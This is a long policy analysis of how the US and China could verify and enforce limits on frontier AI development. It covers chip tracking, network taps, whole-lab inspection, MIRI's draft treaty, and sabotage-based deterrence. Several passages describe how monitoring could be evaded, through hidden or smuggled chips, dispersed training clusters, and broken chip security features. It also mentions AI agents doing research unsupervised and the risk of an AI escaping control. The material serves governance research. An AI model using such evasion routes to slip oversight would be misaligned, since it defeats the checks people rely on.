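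Enforcers can also wrongly conclude that a country is cheating. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors destroyed most of Iraq's banned weapons, and Iraq got rid of much of the rest without keeping convincing records. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003 to remove stockpiles that turned out not to exist. An AI agreement would need a way for countries to prove they are complying, in addition to a way to prove violations.

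### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

These disputes moved slowly compared with AI development. The main response came six years after the first evidence for the Soviet radar, eleven years after for the Russian missile and thirteen years after for the Soviet germ programme. The fastest negotiated result, North Korea's plutonium freeze, took about two years. In Gan's example, a cheating country needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

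Nuclear inspectors also have something easier to measure. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are scarce, hard to make and radioactive. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, and its chemists could tell from waste samples that North Korea had lied about events two years earlier. Advanced chips are scarce and countable too, but they hold no physical trace of what they computed last year, so an inspector who arrives late has nothing to analyse unless someone kept an accurate log.

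Limits on AI are easier to enforce than limits on nuclear material in one respect, because hidden AI chips lose much of their value within several years as newer ones appear, while Iran's missing uranium will remain usable indefinitely.

Algorithms are harder to control than missiles or nuclear material. When inspectors watched a missile being destroyed under the INF Treaty, they knew that missile was gone. A company can delete a forbidden model but keep a copy on a few storage drives, and its researchers will remember the method that improved it. Nuclear know-how also spreads, but a bomb design is useless without fissile material. A better training method makes every legal chip more productive, so a violator could return to full compliance and still keep most of its gain.

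Civilian use also makes violations harder to identify. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to about 5%, and weapons use about 90%, so inspectors can tell the two apart by measuring enrichment. AI chips are harder to police because the same chips can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day. Germany exploited a similar overlap when the Treaty of Versailles restricted its armed forces. Its manufacturers developed military aircraft as commercial planes and tanks as civilian vehicles. The Allied inspectors left in 1927 with many disputes unresolved, mostly because Britain and France had tired of the argument.

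Checking civilian technology closely enough to rule out cheating also exposes things a state wants to protect. The political scientist Vaynman and a co-author argue that arms control is so rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. This problem is acute for proposals to send inspectors into AI companies, because the model weights and methods they would examine are what a rival would most like to steal.

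Widespread civilian use of AI would also make penalties more expensive to impose. Governments could isolate North Korea at little expense to themselves, but cutting China or the United States off from AI chips, models and customers would hurt businesses in dozens of countries, including those imposing the penalty. Iklé expected injured countries to hesitate when a response endangered something they valued more, which here would include much of their own trade.

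## How the United States and China could check each other

An inspector checking an AI agreement would have to find out what hundreds of thousands of chips had computed, in a country whose government might be helping to hide it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed plans for doing this, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It concludes that states could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI work, but that engineers still have to build or properly test much of the technology.

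### What each side would have to prove

Each country would declare what its AI chips were doing. The other would then check that the declarations were true and that there was no large stock of undeclared chips.

Suppose a Chinese company declares that a cluster of 20,000 chips spent March serving customers with a certain model. American inspectors would want evidence that this model produced the answers customers received, that it had passed any tests the agreement required, and that the cluster did no other work that month. They would also want evidence that nobody in China was running another 20,000 chips in secret.

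Baker and colleagues deal only with large-scale computing, which they define as using thousands of AI chips for several months. That exempts universities and small firms, but it also excludes most small research experiments. Their plan has six layers of checks, three based on hardware and three on people. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the others would provide backup if one failed.

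### Checks based on hardware

The most revealing checks would use security features inside AI chips. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could then keep a signed record of every job. These records would show which code and data produced a model and expose a training run that a company had declared as serving customers. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their data, so American inspectors could test a Chinese model without getting a copy of it. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of this. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

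These features may not withstand a government that has the chips in its own buildings. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar protections in leading companies' products. Each country would also have to trust records signed by chips that its rival might have designed or made. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some designs also block forbidden jobs on the chip itself. Whoever controlled the permissions could then shut down a rival's data centres, so the paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any such step.

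Network taps are separate devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors would compare the sample with the declared job to see whether the cluster had run something else. Engineers can design taps purely for security and attach them to existing chips. But the most thorough taps need access to connections that manufacturers build in beside the chips, so using them would require redesigning that hardware. Taps are also useless on encrypted data unless the owner shares the key. Each government would suspect the other of using the devices to spy, so both would have to agree on one simple design, take apart randomly chosen devices and keep the rest off the internet. Few people have worked on any of this. Research grants in 2024 for a related device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, totaled $4.1 million, which would buy about 140 H100 chips.

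Inspectors would use analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power draw and temperature, to estimate how much computing a data centre did. They would then subtract the computing used by the declared jobs. If the estimate is 100 units and the declared jobs account for 97, about 3 units could have gone to forbidden work, plus or minus the measurement error. To confirm that the declared jobs happened, inspectors would re-run random segments of them on a small cluster that both countries trusted.

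The measurement error could be large. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 FLOP in theory might take 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. Inspectors would have to confirm that the extra computation came from this repetition. Installing one sensor per server rack would be fairly quick but give imprecise measurements, while one per chip would require making and installing millions of devices.

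### Checks based on people

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can uncover anything an employee might see, from a mislabelled training run to a hidden data centre. Under the plan, employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations, and inspectors would regularly meet employees in person so that a government could not easily silence them. How well this worked would depend on how many people knew about a breach and how loyal they were.

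Whistleblowing could become less reliable as AI agents take over research and fewer employees need to know what a project is for. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people knew about a breach and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the 1% is invented and people who fear the same government do not decide independently.

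Interviewing employees can work even when they don't want to help, because people who agree on a false story may contradict one another. Inspectors could stick to a narrow list of agreed questions to protect trade secrets. Arms control inspectors have long used interviews, and they could start at once, but a small group of well-prepared witnesses might lie successfully.

National intelligence agencies can look for breaches without the other side's permission, using informants, intercepted messages, hacking and satellites. They already do this work, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an agency may refuse to reveal how it knows something, and other countries cannot easily check its claims. The false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion gives other countries good reason to ask for more evidence.

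### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of dozens of methods and estimated how long each would take to design and introduce. "High" feasibility means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means a method needs some innovation, which a group of fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

| Method | What it would help to show | Feasibility | Time needed |
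|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Where declared chips are | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips | Declared chips are present | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | Chips do not leave unnoticed | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | Chips have not moved | High | 2 to 4 years |
| Satellite images | Possible undeclared sites | High | Under 1 year |
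| Slow links between groups of chips | Chips are not in a large training run | High | Under 1 year |
| Sensors on chips | How hard chips are working | High | 1 to 3 years |
| Adding up declared and measured compute | Little compute is unexplained | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of declared jobs | Declared jobs really happened | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Confidential computing | Test results are genuine | Medium | 1 to 4 years |
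| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Chips follow agreed rules | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

The ratings assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scher and Thiergart call this assumption very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Most methods for finding and counting chips could start soon, but methods for proving what the chips are doing would generally take longer.

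Inspectors could restrict large training runs by limiting the speed of connections between groups of, for instance, 128 chips. Chips in a large training run exchange huge amounts of data, but a small group of chips can answer customers in text without much contact with other groups. Inspectors could check the cables and cameras without reading any code. The method would make service worse for some customers, such as those who need video, and could stop working if developers learned to train models with less communication.

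The estimates are two years old, but two years of work have not necessarily been done since. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, most of the specific problems they listed had received little or no attention. The blog post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines ways to prove that chips are only serving customers, not training models. Its author knew of no prototype accurate enough to give confidence that it would slow training substantially, but later added that some of the necessary methods were probably workable and might have prototypes within months.

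### Finding undeclared compute

Even a perfect check on declared chips would not detect chips that a government failed to declare. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking every advanced chip from the factory onwards, which is practical for new chips because fewer than 20 plants make them. They treat searches for secret data centres as a backup. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and satellites can rarely tell which ones contain AI chips. Power use helps identify only large sites. About 500 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 7,700 H100s.

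Chips that companies already own are a bigger problem, especially in China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, but the estimate's range is too wide for inspectors to work out the true total from sales records. Declaring smuggled chips could also mean admitting that somebody had broken US export law. Chinese companies would be more likely to declare them if the United States promised not to use the declarations for prosecutions or sanctions.

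Even small inspection errors would matter. If inspectors missed 2% of 2 million chips, those 40,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a week, or run many experiments.

### Limits on research

A rule that covered only large training runs would let better methods accumulate, so some proposals would also ban certain research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify such a ban. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, but Scher is open in the paper about being uncertain how easy verification would be.

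An algorithmic idea leaves no physical trace, and testing it may require very few chips. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

Tracking compute would still help, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale. A secret group would eventually need far more chips to find out which of its ideas worked and to train a powerful model using those ideas. Inspectors could review training runs on declared clusters for methods that did not exist before the ban. Even if they never found the group, they could stop it from using the largest data centres.

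Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which makes interviews more practical. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff. Scher also proposes funding research into better lie detection, although scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues advise against developing such technology because governments could abuse it. Their caution seems right for an agreement that would include an authoritarian state.

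As a model for rewarding whistleblowers, Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that broke an AI agreement would probably not pay a fine, so the other members would have to fund the rewards. Scher also suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could matter more than money to a researcher who risked prison at home.

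Tips are of limited use unless someone can investigate them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. An AI agreement could include the same rule and still produce no inspections if no government is willing to make the accusation.

Most researchers would probably obey a ban. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, ten years under the ban would produce as much progress as about five weeks to one year at the old speed.

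AI agents could change that calculation, because once they can do the research, a secret project needs chips but few human experts. This is a large part of why Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Automation would help inspectors at declared companies, where AI could screen all the code and show a person only the suspected breaches. However, a government could use the same monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

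### The case for whole-lab inspection

Most of the hardware methods are slow to develop because they try to prove compliance without revealing secrets. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, argues that governments could drop the secrecy requirement and start now. It proposes "whole-lab inspection," in which the United States and China would send human inspectors into each other's leading AI companies.

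The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. They would see about as much as a company's head of security but could not operate anything. Companies already store most of this information. According to the commentary, most of them also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. AI agents would search the records for possible breaches of the limits, and inspectors could then question the engineers and examine the machines.

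This much access would let governments enforce specific rules. Inspectors policing a ban on autonomous AI research would start with the jobs that used the most compute and ask what each was for. They could also check how long agents worked without supervision and whether an agent had started a training run. If a model had been trained further, they could measure how much it had improved and look at what its training data was meant to teach. An agreement could then allow work on safety or medicine while restricting general improvements in capability.

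According to the commentary, both governments would accept inspectors out of self-interest, because mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or an AI that escaped control would harm both countries wherever it began. Inspections would reveal little more, it argues, because secrets already leak through job changes, publications, spies and hackers. Governments would look for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips in declared data centres, then checking satellite images and electricity use. The resulting slowdown could last many years, leaving time to develop better technology.

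The central claim is plausible for any company that inspectors can enter, because inspectors who can read the code and talk to the engineers do not have to infer what a chip is doing from its power use. Scher and Thiergart also find that greater access can often make up for missing technology. METR's staff at Anthropic are trying something similar on a small scale, but Anthropic invited them and they do not work for a rival government.

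### Where whole-lab inspection could fail

Secret projects are the clearest gap, because inspectors at declared companies would not see them. The chip audit would work better for future chips than for the smuggled chips already in China. It might rule out a hidden project with several hundred thousand chips, which would be a major achievement, but it could not rule out one with a few thousand. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a small project could achieve, which will keep increasing as algorithms improve.

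The argument about trade secrets is weaker. Companies do leak, but a spy who steals some files learns less than an inspector with permission to read all of them. Companies are also trying to improve their security. Anthropic delayed a training run partly to protect its model weights, and if such efforts succeed, inspection would reveal secrets a rival could not otherwise get.

The disclosure could also make an agreement less stable. A cheating country whose inspectors had spent a year reading the leader's code might catch up in much less than the 8.6 months in Gan's example. Whole-lab inspection would make detection more likely but leave less time to respond. If the agreement collapsed, neither country could take back what the other had learned.

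Some safeguards would reduce this risk. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information human auditors can send out, possibly by isolating volunteer auditors while they work. A national inspection office could also hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. AI auditors might eventually be better, because operators can erase an AI's memory of what it read, but both governments would have to trust the AI. Each safeguard takes time to arrange, so whole-lab inspection with the strongest protection for secrets would take the longest to set up.

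The commentary does not discuss how many inspectors the system would need. Twenty at each of five American and six Chinese companies would make 220, compared with roughly 280 at the IAEA. At IFP's figure of $457,000 per employee, they would cost about $100 million a year, which both governments could easily afford. It would be much harder to find 220 people who understand frontier AI, can work in the other country's language and are willing to leave industry.

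An inspector's daily work would look very much like espionage, and a government in a dispute with the inspector's country might be tempted to arrest the inspector. The INF Treaty gave inspectors diplomatic protections against this, and an AI agreement could do the same. Host countries have also traditionally had officials escort nuclear inspectors. Escorts would reassure a company worried about theft, but an engineer would be unlikely to report a breach in front of a government official.

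Military work is another omission. Neither government would let its rival read the code of its weapons or intelligence systems, but if an agreement exempted military projects, forbidden research could move into them. A compromise would exempt a fixed number of chips and let inspectors count them without seeing what they run. The number would have to be small, since even 2% of China's chips at the end of 2025 was about 40,000 chips.

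A government could also refuse to admit inspectors, or expel them later. The United States would probably need a new law to make American companies admit Chinese inspectors, like the one Congress passed for chemical weapons inspectors in 1998. An expulsion would at least give the other country a clear warning on the first day, which is far better than years of argument over ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. AI Frontiers proposes responding to a refusal with export controls or sabotage of chip suppliers and training runs, though sabotage might start the kind of conflict that the agreement was meant to prevent.

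### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have not agreed to any inspections or to a limit on the pace of AI development. Their written commitments date from President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both reported a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

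Neither step restricts what a company may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The incident channel could also support a later agreement, because asking the other side for an explanation is a sensible first response to unclear evidence of a breach.

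The only evidence of what the leaders agreed at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, is what officials said afterwards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Even a clear agreement would govern the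 use of weapons and would not limit the pace of AI development.

The two presidents sounded further apart on broader rules. Euronews' headline was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US rule against renting large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies took effect on the day they met. Xi gives up little by calling for cooperation until somebody asks China to admit inspectors, and Trump's rejection of global regulation does not necessarily rule out a deal between the two countries. Neither president has yet had to respond to a concrete proposal for mutual inspection.

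The United States and China could begin technical cooperation before they reach a political agreement. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in July 2026 that both countries would benefit from sharing advances in AI testing and safety. It also noted that China has the world's most extensive AI regulations, which require models to be registered and tested, so Chinese companies are already used to making declarations to their own government. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes followed by attempts to break the equipment. The two countries could start with a few hundred chips each, running only models that are already public. This would put few secrets at risk and show whether each side's engineers could convince the other's that their chips were doing what they had declared.

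## A draft treaty to halt the most advanced AI development

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until the world could build such systems safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and they call their numerical limits guesses.

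### Members and limits

Any country could join the treaty, but an Executive Council would run it, and at first the council's only members would be the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, so either country could block almost any decision. Scher and colleagues accept this because no agreement would work without both countries, and because a small council can revise the rules quickly. A technical body under the council, led by a director-general, would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

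Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a facility it had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and, subject to inspection, could keep running existing models for customers. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also monitor the factories that make AI chips, and the council could cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

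The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The limit for further training of an existing model is 10^23, because dozens of models had already passed the main limit by mid-2025 and anyone can download many of them. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. Runs between 10^22 and the applicable limit need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

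The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach these limits if each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Number of H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | About 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 40,000 | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 17 hours |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency. Under either set of assumptions, a small laboratory would not break the main limit by accident, but someone with 1,000 hidden chips could break it within a month. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman, also at the institute, found that dispersed small clusters could evade the draft's limits and proposed tighter registration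 rules.

A training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would probably not be dangerous in itself, since DeepSeek's V3 used about three times as much. But better training methods shrink the safety margin. If they keep improving at the past rate of about threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as much computing today.

The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training them outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Each country would set its own penalties for researchers who broke the rules. The draft requires these to be strong enough to deter violations but specifies no fines or prison terms. A footnote suggests that countries consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence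 as a crime against humanity.

The draft mainly controls training, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. That assumption is already out of date, since AI agents now do part of this research. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training, which would require more intrusive inspections.

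### From a suspicion to a penalty

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of an undeclared data centre in China. The United States would notify China, the director-general and the council. China would have to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. If the explanation was unconvincing, the United States could ask the council for a challenge inspection, for which the draft requires "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. Once the council agreed, China would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and in the meantime foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both countries would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

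Inspectors could arrive about six days after the first complaint, which is very fast for arms control. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, and China could vote against inspecting itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, has the opposite default, so an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Copying that rule would strengthen the AI draft, although inspections that neither country could block might also make both less willing to sign.

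The council could stall again over whether a violation had occurred. If it found one, it could demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These measures might work well against a smaller country that had antagonized both the United States and China, but the council could use them against either of those two only if that country voted in favor.

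Consensus matters most for a hidden project, where the accuser is likely to have the weakest evidence. It matters less at declared data centres, where inspectors would already be present and both governments would receive all the monitoring data.

A country could still act alone if the council blocked its complaint. The draft lets any member take Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that someone is breaking the main rules to develop superintelligence, or is about to. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force.

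Under the draft, such an attack must be necessary and proportionate, and it must not serve as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but because it needs consensus, the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

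This means that when the two main members accuse each other, a blocked inspection could lead almost directly to unilateral action. The accuser would judge its own evidence, which is dangerous, as the false intelligence about Iraq in 2003 shows. The promise not to retaliate is also least believable from the country under attack. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself, and that explicit conditions make the threat clearer and abuse harder. They have a point about clarity, but a government that wanted to attack for other reasons could use the article as a legal excuse. A permanent panel of technical experts, required to publish its view of the evidence within a day or two, would make such abuse harder without giving anyone another veto.

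### Countries that never join

The draft includes measures to discourage countries from staying out. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could end that access too. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join for security and access to AI, and expect some that refuse to face sanctions.

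A non-member that tried to build superintelligence would also face Protective Actions. The legal basis for this is weak. A treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an "armed attack", and few lawyers would describe a training run as one. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat may justify acting before an armed attack.

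Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. The draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty without becoming a member. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman's critique of a different plan for a US-Chinese deal, predicts that South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and other chipmaking countries would bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the industry.

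### How a treaty would end

The draft has no end date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a condition borrowed from arms control treaties. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. These terms might keep a small country in the treaty, but it seems very unlikely that the United States or China would dismantle its AI industry to comply with a treaty it was leaving.

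Most supporters of a halt also want it to end if AI becomes safe enough, but earlier treaties offer little guidance on how to specify when that should happen. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered a single country that wanted to leave.

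Finke compares several ways to decide when to relax a limit on training compute. A fixed date is easy to check, but it will arrive whether or not AI has become safer, and developers can spend the final months preparing to race. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate test, but governments would argue over how much was enough. A long period without AI accidents is easier to observe, but it may be weak evidence that more capable models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

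The recommended compromise is a five-year agreement under which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, and members would need time to stay ahead of a non-member that had started building one.

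A treaty that stopped training but let companies keep buying chips could make the race much faster once the treaty ended. When the Washington Naval Treaty's limits on warships expired at the end of 1936, Japan still needed about four years to build the battleship Yamato, which was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. AI developers would already have their data centres, so chips that had been idle or serving customers could start training a frontier model almost immediately. Each country would have reason to start first.

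Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates the size of this effect for a deal proposed by the AI Futures Project. Under the deal, the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. These figures extend a rough relationship far beyond anything researchers have observed, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

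A treaty's terms could make its end less dangerous. If a cap on chip production let total compute double, the same relationship implies an intelligence explosion about 1.6 times faster, compared with 25 times in the 2033 example. Raising the training limit in small steps, as Finke envisages, would avoid a single date on which everyone could start racing. The treaty could also continue by default until members agreed to relax it, so that a failed negotiation would not end it. A departing country would have to keep obeying the limits and admitting inspectors throughout the notice period, because 12 months' notice would give no protection if the country could exceed the training limit on the first day.

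### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals may restrain one another without signing anything. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares attack because the other could destroy it in return.

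The argument is that a country that built superintelligence might dominate all others if it kept control of it, and could cause a catastrophe for everyone if it didn't. Rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project in either case, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A government that expected sabotage would gain little from starting such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in roughly this position.

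The threat requires a clear trigger, which AI development doesn't provide. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a company can automate its research a little more each month without crossing any obvious line. A rival risks attacking an ordinary commercial project if it acts early, or acting too late if it waits for certainty. Hendrycks and colleagues propose more transparency about AI projects and an agreed ladder of escalation, so that each government knows which activities would provoke which response. That would help, but agreeing on the ladder would require much of the negotiation that deterrence was supposed to avoid.

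Sabotage also works best against a large data centre at a known address. A hidden or dispersed project is harder to hit, and destroying a building would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a follow-up to the strategy from Hendrycks and colleagues, accepts that states cannot robustly deter non-state groups and argues that states should stop them from acquiring large numbers of chips.

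The remaining difficulty is whether a government would risk a war. China might hesitate to bomb a data centre in Virginia, and American leaders might count on that hesitation. A cyberattack is less dangerous to launch, but the victim may repair the damage within weeks or retaliate against power stations. Building data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, would reduce civilian deaths and make a limited strike easier to contemplate, but it would still be an attack by one nuclear-armed country on another.

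### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines an agreement with a threat of this kind. In its Plan A scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. Both countries would open their AI research to public view, forbid a rapid intelligence explosion and continue to build data centres.

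Each country would be able to destroy the compute that the other had added since signing, so that the new chips would not speed up the race if the deal failed. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes this as a version of the 2025 sabotage idea. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, explained two ways to do it in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New American chips could stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips could depend on a code from the United States. Each country could also build its new data centres within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

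If the deal collapsed and Chinese forces moved to seize the centres in Mongolia, the American operators would presumably destroy their own chips first. Kokotajlo thinks this would be much less likely to start a world war than missiles fired at Virginia, though he accepts that it could. Each country would also keep a protected reserve of chips, which the plan calls cold storage, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal, so that a collapse would return both countries to close to their original positions.

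Friedman objects that making data centres easy to destroy does not necessarily make a deal stable, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take their place, and that some would welcome the money and the influence over AI. Mongolia, for instance, might ask for part ownership of the data centres. Such incentives might persuade a country to host them, but a future Mongolian government could still change its mind or take sides in a crisis.

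Hidden projects are a concern for Plan A as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would still leave tens of thousands untraced in China alone. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, written by a co-author of the plan, gives a chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal or forces the others to abandon it.

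Kokotajlo replies that anyone who thinks a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the largest companies, with far more chips, to get there within months if nobody limits them. This is a good reason to prefer the deal to an open race, but a weaker reason to think the deal would last, since a secret project would have years to work while everyone else held back.

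Plan A is also vague about who decides that the deal has failed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for explaining in detail how each side would watch and threaten the other without including any decision procedures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has such procedures but lets either power block them. Under Plan A, companies would publish live logs of their research, so Kokotajlo expects rivals to notice a dangerous experiment very quickly and demand that it stop. If the company refused, a government would still have to decide whether the experiment justified destroying both countries' new data centres.

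### Whether either side would carry out the threat

Forethought considers this the plan's most serious weakness. Under nuclear deterrence, a country holds back because its enemy would strike in return. Fear of retaliation would likewise discourage China from destroying American data centres, because it would lose its own. China might prefer to keep its data centres and join the race.

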